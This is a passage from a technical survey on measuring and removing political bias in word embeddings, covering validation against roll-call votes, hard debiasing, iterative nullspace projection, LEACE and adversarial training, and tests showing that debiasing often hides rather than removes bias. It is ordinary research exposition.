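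Agreement between the two measures rules out some quirks of word2vec, but both use the same debates and word lists, so any problem in those affects both. Walter and colleagues changed the anti-communist lists for the period after 1949 to reflect changes in the language. The parties in parliament also changed, and communists were present in only two of the nine periods. In a sample of the pre-1945 text, about 23% of lines had scanning errors. Pointwise mutual information is also noisy for rare words, which is a particular concern in the tiny Nazi-era corpus, where a word needed only two occurrences to be included.

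Walter and colleagues' results also include a clear case of topic looking like prejudice. In the Federal Republic, words relating to Jews stayed close to negative-sentiment words, while the patriotic version of the bias seemed to fall. They explain that parliament was discussing the Holocaust and Germany's responsibility for it, so "murder" and "death" appeared near "Jew" because speakers were condemning antisemitism.

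### Votes, experts, surveys and donations

The controls so far use only the text. External validation compares the measurement with outside data. Expert placements of parties can show whether a scale puts whole parties in a sensible order. Roll-call votes provide a comparison for individual legislators, surveys provide one for the public, and donations can indicate the allegiance of people who never vote in a parliament. Rheault and Cochrane found a correlation of about 0.92 between their scale and voting scores, which is good evidence that the scale isn't mostly noise.

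The gap between two parties can produce a correlation that high by itself, though. Imagine two parties of equal size whose members have average voting scores of −0.45 and 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party. Now take a measure that contains nothing except party membership, with the same value for every Democrat and the same value for every Republican. Its correlation with the voting scores is

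0.45 / √(0.45² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.95

Anything that separates the parties cleanly will therefore do well, including the names of members' states or thanks to their own leaders. A better test is whether the measure predicts differences among members of the same party. Li and colleagues call for a check of incremental validity, which here would mean testing whether the text score still helps predict votes after accounting for party, state and topic. They also want evidence that a measure is unrelated to things it shouldn't capture, such as text length or style.

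A successful prediction may not show what caused the outcome. Lauretig (2019), in *Identification, Interpretability, and Bayesian Word Embeddings*, built a scale from "peace" to "war" and applied it to declassified American diplomatic documents. More warlike language was associated with more hostile actions by the United States, which supports the scale measuring something real. But officials may have written about war because they saw a crisis coming, in which case their language didn't cause the hostile actions.

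In the same paper, Lauretig found that presidents' inaugural addresses became less internationalist after 1945, contrary to theories of international relations. He offers plausible explanations, such as that international action had become too normal to need mentioning. But there are only 58 addresses, and without an outside measure of internationalism it is hard to tell whether the addresses really changed in this way or the scale is faulty.

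Outside evidence is even scarcer for single words. Legislators have voting records, but there is no comparable record of what people mean by "immigration". Asking Democrats and Republicans which words they associate with it would test a difference in meaning more directly than any correlation between a party's average position and its votes.

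## Removing the political component: projection, neutralisation and erasure

A researcher who trusts a measurement of political association may want to remove that association from the vectors, for instance before building a search engine on them. This usually requires choosing which directions in the space to treat as political and which vectors to change. The directions can come from hand-picked word pairs or from classifiers trained on labelled text. Adversarial training doesn't require choosing directions and instead adjusts the vectors until a classifier can no longer detect the association. Researchers developed most of these methods for gender, and some of the steps work poorly for politics.

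### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues remove an association in three steps:

1. Find the bias subspace B by the same principal component analysis that gives a gender axis, keeping the first k components. For gender they used k = 1.
2. Neutralise every word that ought to carry no association. If w_B is the part of the word's vector that lies in B, the new vector is (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖. The division brings its length back to 1.
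3. Equalise sets of words that should differ only in the attribute, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If μ is the average of the set and ν = μ − μ_B is the part of that average outside B, each word becomes

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

With one bias direction and a pair of words, equalising gives both words the same vector ν outside that direction and puts them at equal distances on either side of zero along it. A political version might equalise "Republican" and "Democrat" and neutralise "budget". "Budget" then has no component along the bias direction, so its dot product with either party name equals its dot product with ν. Every neutralised word is therefore exactly as similar to one word in an equalised set as to any other. This guarantee doesn't cover the similarity between two neutralised words.

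Centring the pair (subtracting μ_B) matters because "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of the axis in the Google News vectors. Scaling them without centring would have given them identical vectors.

Equalising also destroys some useful distinctions, such as the legal sense that "grandfather" has and "grandmother" lacks. It would do more damage to the political pairs that Gordon and colleagues used. Equalising "right" and "left" and neutralising "correct" would leave "correct" no closer to "right" than to "left".

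For such cases Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version, which looks for one linear transformation T of the whole table that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

The columns of W are all the word vectors, and the columns of N are the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between words, and the second penalises any component of the neutral vectors that remains in the bias subspace. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. With λ set to 0.2, the method removed less of the gender bias than the hard version did.

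In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) subtract one direction from every word vector, without exception. They tested five pairs of pronouns and chose "himself" and "herself" because removing the direction between them brought a separate set of gendered word pairs closest together. They also warn that some biases have no suitable pair of opposite words. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on political forums by finding the subspace without seed words or party labels, and their method allows for more than two ideologies.

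### Which words keep their politics

Hard debiasing needs a list of words to leave unchanged. For gender this list is short: Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "brother", checked the results by hand, and ended up with 218 words out of 26,377. They then trained a linear classifier on those words and applied it to all 3 million words and phrases, which gave 6,449 exceptions. The classifier had an F-score of 0.63 on words held back from training (1 would be perfect), so even for gender the longer list must contain a fair number of mistakes.

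Very few words are political by definition, though "Republican" and "socialist" probably are. "Pelosi" isn't, but neutralising the name would delete her party, which is a fact about her. "Abortion" names both a medical procedure and one of the main disputes in American politics. "Illegal alien" is partisan because of who says it, which a dictionary definition doesn't show.

A rule that neutralised every word with a partisan skew in usage would also change the names of the political topics themselves. In *Inflating Topic Relevance with Ideology*, Guo, Hwa and colleagues (2020) asked experts for search terms that would find tweets about immigration and gun control. They then compared how people who followed only Hillary Clinton and people who followed only Donald Trump used each term around the 2016 election. They classed 49 of the 63 terms as leaning towards one group. "Gun control" and "immigration"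 leaned towards Trump's followers, while "gun violence" and the single word "guncontrol" leaned towards Clinton's.

The three treatments suit different words. Party names and politicians probably belong on the list of exceptions, or in equalised pairs if other words should be equally close to both. Neutralising makes more sense for rival names such as "estate tax" and "death tax", because the aim is to bring them together, and equalising would keep them apart along the political direction. The best treatment for issue words such as "abortion" depends on what the vectors are for. Since drawing up the list takes so much judgement, a careful study would publish it and repeat the removal with other people's lists, as Antoniak and Mimno recommend for seed words.

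### Whether to remove it at all

Removal deletes some true information. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan call some of the associations in their vectors "simply veridical", such as those that reflect the share of women in different careers. Sutton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender association of 62 occupations and the ratio of men to women in those jobs in the United Kingdom. After they removed the gender direction, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. The new vectors would therefore be of little use for studying gender ratios in British jobs. Similarly, a program meant to recognise partisan framing would do worse without the information that Republicans prefer the term "death tax".

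Bryson (2016) raised a different objection in a blog post about hard debiasing. Language changes mostly through fashion and necessity, and sometimes through editors, academics or government bodies. If programs generate language from altered meanings, people who read enough of it may change how they talk, and the companies that altered the meanings will have set the new norms. Bryson preferred to give people measurements of their bias and let them change their own culture deliberately, and described the alternative as "injected subliminal cultural change". She also worried that programs would be harder to understand if they didn't use language as people do.

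The case for removal is that software can amplify an association as well as record it. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science student among university web pages that differ only in the students' names. If the vector for "John" is closer to computing terms than the vector for "Mary", John's page comes first, more people read it, and the gap between men and women widens. They accept that the original vectors may contain statistics useful for special purposes, but recommend erring "on the side of neutrality". Guo and colleagues worry that if a program trained on one side's search terms mostly retrieves that side's tweets, social scientists may draw the wrong conclusions from the sample.

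These positions conflict less than they appear to, because researchers can still use the original table to measure framing after removal. Bryson's question about who chooses is harder to resolve, especially in politics. Most people would agree that "nurse" should be equally close to "he" and "she", but there is no such agreement about "illegal alien". A score of zero on a political axis only means that a word is halfway between two sets of seed words. If one party describes an issue more accurately than the other, the halfway point is less accurate than that party's own usage.

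### What a single direction leaves in place

Suppose a researcher has settled all this and removes one political direction g, of length 1, from every word. Leaving out the rescaling, each vector x becomes

x′ = x − (g·x)g

The difference between two words is then

x′ − y′ = (x − y) − (g·(x − y))g

and its squared length is

‖x′ − y′‖² = ‖x − y‖² − 2(g·(x − y))² + (g·(x − y))² = ‖x − y‖² − (g·(x − y))²

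Removing the political component reduces the squared distance between two words by the square of the difference between their political scores. If both words lean heavily towards the same party, their scores are similar, so the distance between them hardly changes even though both scores drop to zero.

Here is an illustration with invented vectors, where g = (1, 0, 0) and a positive score means conservative usage:

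| Word | Original vector | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| aliens | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0) |
| invasion | (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) | (0, 0.768, 0.224) |
| refugees | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |
| asylum | (−0.6, 0.224, 0.768) | (0, 0.224, 0.768) |

Every political score is now 0, so direct bias along g is also 0. But the cosine between "aliens" and "invasion" has only fallen from 0.97 to 0.96, as has the cosine between "refugees" and "asylum". Cosines between words from opposite sides used to run from −0.36 to −0.02 and now run from 0 to 0.54. The two sides are therefore closer together, but each word's nearest neighbour is still its partner from the same side, so someone who saw only the new vectors could still sort the words into their original sides.

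In real text this would happen if conservative words shared contexts that the seed words don't. The remaining clusters aren't necessarily a fault, though. Refugees apply for asylum, so "refugees" and "asylum" would be close in any sensible embedding.

### Iterative nullspace projection

An obvious response is to remove more directions and let the data choose them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call their version iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The nullspace of a linear classifier is the set of vectors for which its weights give a score of zero. The algorithm works as follows:

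1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, such as party, from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace. With two labels the classifier has a single weight vector, so this means subtracting the component along it, as in neutralisation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

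Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, and that the combined operation is a projection onto the vectors that all the classifiers score as zero. With two labels, n rounds remove at most n dimensions. A linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy after they removed directions based on ten hand-picked gender pairs, but with only 54.4% accuracy after they removed ten learned directions. The number of directions was the same, so the more thorough removal came from learning them.

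In the illustration, a classifier trained on the vectors left after the first removal would give "aliens" and "invasion" positive scores along (0, 1, −1). Removing that direction too moves "aliens" and "refugees" to (0, 0.4, 0.4), and "invasion" and "asylum" to (0, 0.496, 0.496). No classifier of any kind could now recover the two camps. But all four vectors also point in the same direction, so every cosine between them is 1 and hardly any meaning remains. Real embeddings have far more than three dimensions, but removal can take many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors of short biographies.

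The method also needs labelled words, and words, unlike speeches, don't come with a party attached. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position on the he–she axis, taking 7,500 from each end and 7,500 from the middle, so the labels came from the kind of axis that hard debiasing uses. A political version could instead label each word by the party that uses it more. This avoids depending on a few seed words, but "immigration" would count as partisan if one party simply talks about it more.

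INLP can succeed on a whole dataset but fail on part of it. Gender may be unpredictable across all the biographies but still predictable among nurses. Likewise, party might be unpredictable across all speeches but easy to predict among speeches on immigration. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore suggest training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen group, such as a single profession. They also state that INLP protects only against linear classifiers and that this protection depends on representative training data.

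### LEACE and the condition Cov(PX, C) = 0

INLP keeps training classifiers because it has no formula for what they could still learn. *LEACE* (2023) provides that formula and uses it in a method called least-squares concept erasure, which blocks all linear classifiers in a single step while changing the vectors as little as possible.

Let X be the vector of a randomly chosen text and C its label. *LEACE* proves that these statements are equivalent:

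- No linear classifier predicts C from X with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function (which includes the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise).
- Every label has the same average vector.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with C.

If Democrats and Republicans have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. A linear classifier's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so both parties get the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every individual score with that shared average never raises the average loss.

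The next step is to find a linear change P that produces zero covariance. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, write the problem as minimising E‖PX − X‖² subject to

Cov(PX, C) = 0

Covariance is linear, so Cov(PX, C) = PΣ_XC, where Σ_XC is the covariance between the original vectors and the labels. P must therefore send every column of Σ_XC to zero. Many matrices do this, including one that deletes everything. The one that changes the vectors least is

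P* = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W

where W is the pseudoinverse of the square root of the vectors' covariance matrix Σ_XX, and ⁺ also stands for the pseudoinverse (an inverse that exists even for matrices without an ordinary one). Adding b = E[X] − P*E[X] keeps the overall average where it was. The procedure is to centre the vectors, rescale them with W so that they vary equally in every direction, find the part that covaries with the label, undo the rescaling, and subtract that part from the original vectors.

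With two parties, Σ_XC has only one independent column, and the formula reduces to

x − [ δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁺δ ] δ

where δ is the difference between the two party averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is short for Σ_XX. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-way label, however many dimensions the vectors have. More labels require more directions, but still far fewer than INLP. In an experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess.

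LEACE differs from ordinary projection when the coordinates are correlated. Suppose two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and only the first covaries with party. Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE sets it to half of the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from a coordinate that doesn't covary with party. The average squared change is 0.75 with LEACE and 1 with ordinary projection. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, the two methods would give the same result. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that for standardised data, subtracting a single direction is a special case of LEACE.

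The choice of direction can matter more than this refinement. Mean projection, which removes the component along the difference between the party averages, makes those averages equal by itself. In the illustration, that difference is (1.2, 0.672, −0.672), which isn't parallel to the hand-picked axis (1, 0, 0). Removing the component along it from the original vectors leaves the four words at the corners of a small rectangle, with "aliens" and "invasion" at opposite corners. "Aliens" is now 0.14 from "refugees" and 0.20 from "invasion", so one projection has removed the old clusters. This case is unusually easy because there are only four words, yet a classifier with a curved boundary could still separate the words on one diagonal from those on the other.

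*LEACE* conjectures that hiding a label from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that strong erasure of nonlinear information often means neutralising a large subspace, which can make the vectors less useful.

Even a linear score can rank the groups after erasure has made their averages equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out. Suppose three Republican speeches score −1, −1 and 2, and three Democratic speeches all score 0. Both averages are 0, but the Democratic speech scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs. The paper also treats leakage within each category of a task as a separate problem that needs its own constraint, as with the nurses in INLP.

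Erasure can also remove too much. If Democrats talk about the climate more than Republicans do, the party averages differ partly because of subject matter, and LEACE removes some of that difference too. Fan and colleagues warn that the projection may alter label-dependent content that researchers want to keep, and so introduce a new bias. SPLINCE, a newer method, keeps the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label while still blocking linear prediction of the unwanted label. A researcher who has topic labels could use it to erase party while preserving topic.

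LEACE works with continuous variables as well as party labels, though for continuous variables the guarantee covers only least-squares regression. A researcher could erase legislators' voting scores instead of their party, which would account for differences among members of the same party.

### Party shifts and differences between words

The methods so far work on one set of vectors at a time, but a study of cross-label distance has two vectors for every word. It helps to split each label-specific vector into three parts:

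vector of word w for party p = m_w + s_p + d_wp

The term m_w is what both parties share in their use of word w. The party shift s_p is the same for every word that party p uses, and the deviation d_wp is specific to word w and party p. The deviations average to zero across words because any nonzero average would be included in s_p.

Suppose the Republican vector minus the Democratic vector is (1, 0.5) for "immigration" and (1, −0.5) for "taxes". Each word's cross-label distance is then √1.25, or about 1.12. The mean difference is (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves differences of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so each distance falls to 0.5. This agrees with the distance identity, since 1.25 − 1² = 0.25 = 0.5².

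The party averages now coincide, so the covariance with party is zero and LEACE would remove nothing more. But each word's vector still differs between the parties, and anyone who knows the word can tell the party from the second coordinate. The Republican value is the higher one for "immigration" and the lower one for "taxes". A linear classifier trained on both words together can't learn these opposite rules.

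The fall from 1.12 to 0.5 may also overstate how well the method works. A shift shared by every word could easily come from style, genre or date, which affect the whole vocabulary. Political framing is more likely to show up in how individual words deviate from that shared shift, because a party frames issues such as immigration and taxes differently. Projecting out the mean difference might therefore remove most of the variation due to style, genre and date but leave most of the political framing in place.

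To remove only the nuisance, a researcher can subtract (1, 0) from every Republican vector. This gives the same cross-label distances as the projection but, unlike the projection, leaves distances within each party unchanged. It only works when the party of each vector is known. Removing the deviations is harder because it requires a separate direction for each word. A researcher could run LEACE on all the contextual vectors of "immigration", then on those of "taxes", and so on, but each word would have to occur often enough in both parties' text to give reliable averages.

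### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the vectors gradually, while a classifier keeps trying to predict the unwanted label from them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe a common design with three parts. An encoder h turns a text x into a vector, a main classifier c uses the vector to predict something useful (y), and an adversary uses it to predict the unwanted label (z). Training adjusts the adversary to lower its loss L(adv(h(x)), z), and adjusts the other two parts to lower

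L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary does this in one pass. It passes the vectors to the adversary unchanged, then multiplies the gradient coming back by −λ, so the encoder moves in the direction that worsens the adversary's predictions.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, noticed that a step that improves the main task can accidentally help the adversary as well. If L_P is the loss on the main task and L_A the adversary's loss, they update the main model's weights using

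∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

The middle term removes the part of the main step that lies along the adversary's gradient, and the last term moves the model in the direction that increases the adversary's loss. They prove that if even an optimal adversary can predict the label no better than it could from the labels' overall proportions, the main model's output is independent of the label. Their proof that training reaches this point assumes convergence and well-behaved loss functions, and they concede that neural networks rarely meet those assumptions.

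They also applied the method to word vectors. The main task was completing analogies, while the adversary tried to predict the gender component of the missing word. They derived that component from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs, so a political version would still depend on the choice of seed words. Training produced a transformation to apply to the word vectors, without changing the originals. In *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, Kenna (2021) retrained the word vectors themselves, which requires the original corpus. The corpus was Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of only 1,312 words, so the encouraging results need repeating on a larger one.

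The main weakness of adversarial training is that the adversary's failure to predict an attribute is poor evidence that the attribute has been removed. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets until the adversary predicted the author's race correctly only 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design, which reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. A likely reason is that the encoder was trained against one adversary whose weights kept changing, while the new classifier had time to learn from fixed vectors. Using larger adversaries, giving the adversary more weight in training, and using several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

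The problem is more manageable when the adversary is linear. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes one linear method, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor and a projection that may remove only a limited number of dimensions. In a comparison on BERT vectors, *LEACE* found that RLACE came close to perfect linear erasure but took about a hundred times as long as the closed-form solution.

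Guo and colleagues used gradient reversal on political text. Their main classifier predicted whether a tweet was about immigration or gun control, while the adversary predicted whether its author followed Clinton or Trump. They raised the adversary's weight gradually from 0 to 1 during training. The retrieved tweets became more balanced between the two groups in 16 of 18 comparisons, but accuracy fell in 14.

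Webson and colleagues built a more elaborate system to separate denotation from connotation. One network turns each original vector into a denotation vector and another turns it into a connotation vector. Two probes examine each result, one predicting the denotation label and the other the party label. The loss for the denotation network is

L_D = σ(denotation probe's loss) + σ(KL divergence between the party probe's prediction and a uniform guess)

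where σ is the sigmoid function. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the probe gives every party the same probability. This target suits a corpus with equal amounts of text from each side. In an unbalanced corpus, a probe with no useful information would predict the actual proportions instead.

The connotation network has the same kind of loss with the roles reversed. A further term, 1 minus a cosine similarity, penalises the system if it can't rebuild the original vector from the two new ones. Without this term, the networks kept only the features that helped the probes and lost the rest of the meaning.

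The denotation labels were harder to get than the party labels. For congressional speeches, Webson and colleagues searched for the short titles of bills, and labelled each speech that mentioned one, along with the next three speeches, with either the bill's title (1,029 in all) or its policy topic (41 in all). They had no such labels for news articles, so they trained the denotation vectors to predict neighbouring words, as word2vec does. Anything the outlet's political leaning couldn't explain then counted as denotation. They admit that this feels backward, since in Frege's account the sense should be left over, not the reference.

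Probe depth mattered a great deal. Webson and colleagues first tried single-layer probes, but training converged before most of the unwanted information was gone. A four-layer probe could still predict the labels from those vectors as well as from the original ones, so the researchers used four-layer probes throughout.

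## Testing whether bias is removed or hidden: the gender experiments

Researchers designed the tests in this section for gender, and nearly all the results concern gender too. The tests carry over to politics fairly easily, because all of them check whether someone can recover a word's old association from its new vector. For a political embedding, the preparation would be:

1. Before removing anything, build a political axis and record every word's component along it.
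2. Label the 500 words furthest towards each pole as left or right, leaving out party names and any other words that the debiasing method deliberately leaves alone.
3. Debias the vectors.
4. Try to recover the old labels from the new vectors.

The labels are only as good as the axis. If the axis mostly reflects formality, the tests will show how much formality survived.

### The original tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, compared each of two debiased embeddings with ordinary vectors trained on the same text. The first was the Google News embedding after hard debiasing. The second was gender-neutral GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch in 2018 to put most of the information about gender in the last coordinate, where users could drop it. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and labelled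 the rest by their component along the he–she direction in the ordinary vectors.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
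| Nonlinear classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The cluster test used k-means to divide the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups, without using their male or female labels. The algorithm starts with two centre points, assigns every word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until nothing changes. After hard debiasing, the groups still matched the old labels for 925 of the 1,000 words.

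A political version would cluster the 1,000 left- and right-leaning words the same way. Chance accuracy is slightly above 50%, because the researcher names the two clusters whichever way fits the labels better. Random clusters would score about 51% with 1,000 words but about 56% with 40, so a short list of partisan terms needs a higher score to be convincing.

The neighbour test counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours (100 in most later studies) originally leaned male, and correlates this count with the word's own original lean. After debiasing, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which also leaned female. For professions, the original lean accounted for 56% of the variation in the count before hard debiasing and 37% afterwards. The political version would count how many neighbours of "amnesty"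 or "deregulation" originally leaned right.

For the classifier test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most gendered words, trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 1,000 of them, and used it to predict the original gender lean of the other 4,000. Hard debiasing raised the number of mistakes from about 70 to about 445, but random guessing would have produced about 2,000. A political version of the test would train the classifier on some partisan words and use it to predict which way others leaned before debiasing.

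They also ran WEAT, using first names instead of words like "girl" and "brother" because the debiasing methods treat explicitly gendered words specially. In the hard-debiased vectors, male and female names still differed in their association with career and family words (p = 0), with mathematics and art (p = 0.00016), and with science and art (p = 0.047). The p-value of exactly 0 suggests that the permutation test did not count the actual grouping of the words among the possible groupings. All three differences were also significant in gender-neutral GloVe. A political version could compare the surnames of senators from the two parties, as long as none of the surnames were used to define the political axis.

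These results fit how projection works, since it barely changes the distance between two words with similar scores on the removed axis. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that debiasing mostly hides the bias. They are less worried about links to "he" and "she" than about a program that learns from biased hiring records. It could learn to favor some male-leaning words and extend that preference to others, even without access to the gender direction.

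### Whether the clusters are only topics

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, object that the remaining clusters may reflect something other than gender. Types of occupation, for example, might differ in ways that happen to line up with stereotypes. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example in a footnote. If science words leaned male before debiasing, "chemist" will still have neighbours that originally leaned male, because it is close to other science words. A perfect score on the neighbour test would then require moving "chemist" away from related words such as "chemistry".

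Debiasing may also have removed only some of the bias. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, projection gives the same vectors as training on a corpus that is unbiased with respect to a chosen set of word pairs. The proof doesn't cover pairs outside that set, which may explain why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs. Schröder and colleagues also mention this explanation, and argue that Gonen and Goldberg's results can't discredit cosine-based measures until someone shows which explanation is right.

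Gonen and Goldberg compared vectors before and after debiasing, which doesn't separate these explanations. Three controls could help, and all of them would also work in tests of political bias.

The easiest check is to repeat the test on an axis with no social or political significance, such as cooking to motoring. This means taking the 500 most extreme words at each end, removing the axis, and clustering the words. If the clusters still match the original labels 92% of the time, then a 92% match for gender or politics is just what happens when one direction is removed from words that differ in many ways.

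Another control is to calculate how well topic alone predicts the label. Suppose 400 of the 500 right-leaning words concern crime and borders and 100 concern health and schools, while the left-leaning words have the opposite split. Someone who knew only each word's topic could guess 80% of the labels correctly. If the clusters match 80% of the labels after debiasing, topic could explain the whole match, but a classifier that gets 93% right must be using something besides topic. The researcher could also take 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning words from each topic, so that topic doesn't predict the label.

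The last control, which requires texts with party labels, is to train a separate embedding on Democratic speeches alone and check the same words. If "aliens" and "invasion" are neighbours there too, their closeness doesn't depend on Republicans using both. If they are neighbours only when both parties' speeches are mixed, party is a more likely explanation.

An engineer building a search system has less reason than a social scientist to discount topical clusters, because the system can favour a party by favouring its topics.

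### How much the results vary

Other researchers have repeated the cluster test and got very different results. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applied hard debiasing to GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, and the clusters of 500 words per gender then matched gender 62.1% of the time. *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports 80.5% with the same number of words and apparently the same vectors, since both studies describe Wikipedia GloVe vectors for 322,636 words. For gender-neutral GloVe, Wang and colleagues got 100%, compared with Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6%.

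The papers don't explain these gaps. They may come from the choice of words, because Wang and colleagues excluded every gender-specific word used in debiasing. They may also depend on whether the vectors were scaled to length 1, which Wang and colleagues found unnecessary and *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* advises against. Someone testing a political embedding should therefore publish the word list and the scaling along with the score.

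Wang and colleagues thought word frequency was interfering with the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained, the length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with only 1.8% for "man" and "woman". They therefore removed one frequency-related component before hard debiasing, and the cluster score fell from 62.1% to 55.5%. But they had tried several components and kept the one with the lowest cluster score on the same 500 words per gender, so the score was not an independent test of the method, and some of the improvement came from that selection.

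The tests can also rank methods differently. Ding and colleagues compared hard debiasing with half-sibling regression, which estimates the gender information in ordinary words from explicitly gendered ones and subtracts it. Half-sibling regression did better on the neighbour test (a correlation of 0.64, against 0.69 for hard debiasing) but much worse on the cluster test (94.1% against 80.5%). Hard debiasing cut the average component along the gender direction by 98%, from 0.0375 to 0.0007, but a classifier still recovered gender with 90.7% accuracy.

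*Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports cluster scores of practically 100% for two of three tables, both before and after hard debiasing. The third went from 61.1% to 60.5%, so the test detected little bias even in the original vectors. A low score after debiasing is therefore weak evidence that bias was removed unless the original score was much higher.

Researchers have also applied these tests to contextual embeddings and to biases other than gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) used the cluster test on professions and found that its own methods didn't fully separate them from gender either. Masking stereotypically male and female names worked slightly better than removing gendered words. Politicians' names might similarly carry party associations that remain after removing words like "Republican".

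*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) ran the neighbour test on professions and religion. Removing three dimensions lowered the correlation for "muslim" from 0.86 to 0.71. For "jew", removing one dimension raised it slightly, from 0.77 to 0.80. Religion, like politics in most countries, has more than two groups, and a subspace that suits one group may not suit another.

Plots of the vectors are a poor substitute for these scores. Hofmann and colleagues plotted political concepts from a socialist and a conservative forum and found strong clustering by ideology within their bias subspace but not in the full vectors. The full vectors contain that subspace, so they also held the ideological information, but the two plotted dimensions didn't show it.

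### Later methods on the same tests

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) did much better than hard debiasing on some of these tests. After 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. The overlap between k-means clusters and gender, on a scale where 0% means no relation, fell from 100% to 0.31%. None of the three WEAT comparisons remained significant. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

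Ravfogel and colleagues also mention that a support vector machine of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance on these vectors. Anyone who ran only that classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone. One failed nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence of removal, and several kinds are worth trying.

All those rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared INLP with a single mean projection:

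| Test on GloVe | 35 rounds of INLP | One mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network's accuracy | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Changed neighbours, out of 120 for random words | 43 | 8 |

INLP's apparent advantage over mean projection on WEAT and SimLex-999 evidently came from having fewer dimensions and had nothing to do with gender. SimLex-999 is a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. INLP raised the correlation with those ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection barely changed it. To test whether removing more gender explained the gain, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection and then removed 34 random directions, and repeated this 500 times. The average correlation was 0.478, and INLP's 0.489 was within the usual range. WEAT scores were also similar to INLP's.

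Every study that removes many political directions should also test the effect of removing the same number of random directions, which takes little extra work. If removing random directions lowers a political WEAT score just as much, the reduction can't be attributed to the method's choice of directions.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, got much the same result using the covariance between vectors and labels to find the directions to remove. Removing two directions reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.2% and left similarity scores intact, but nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender.

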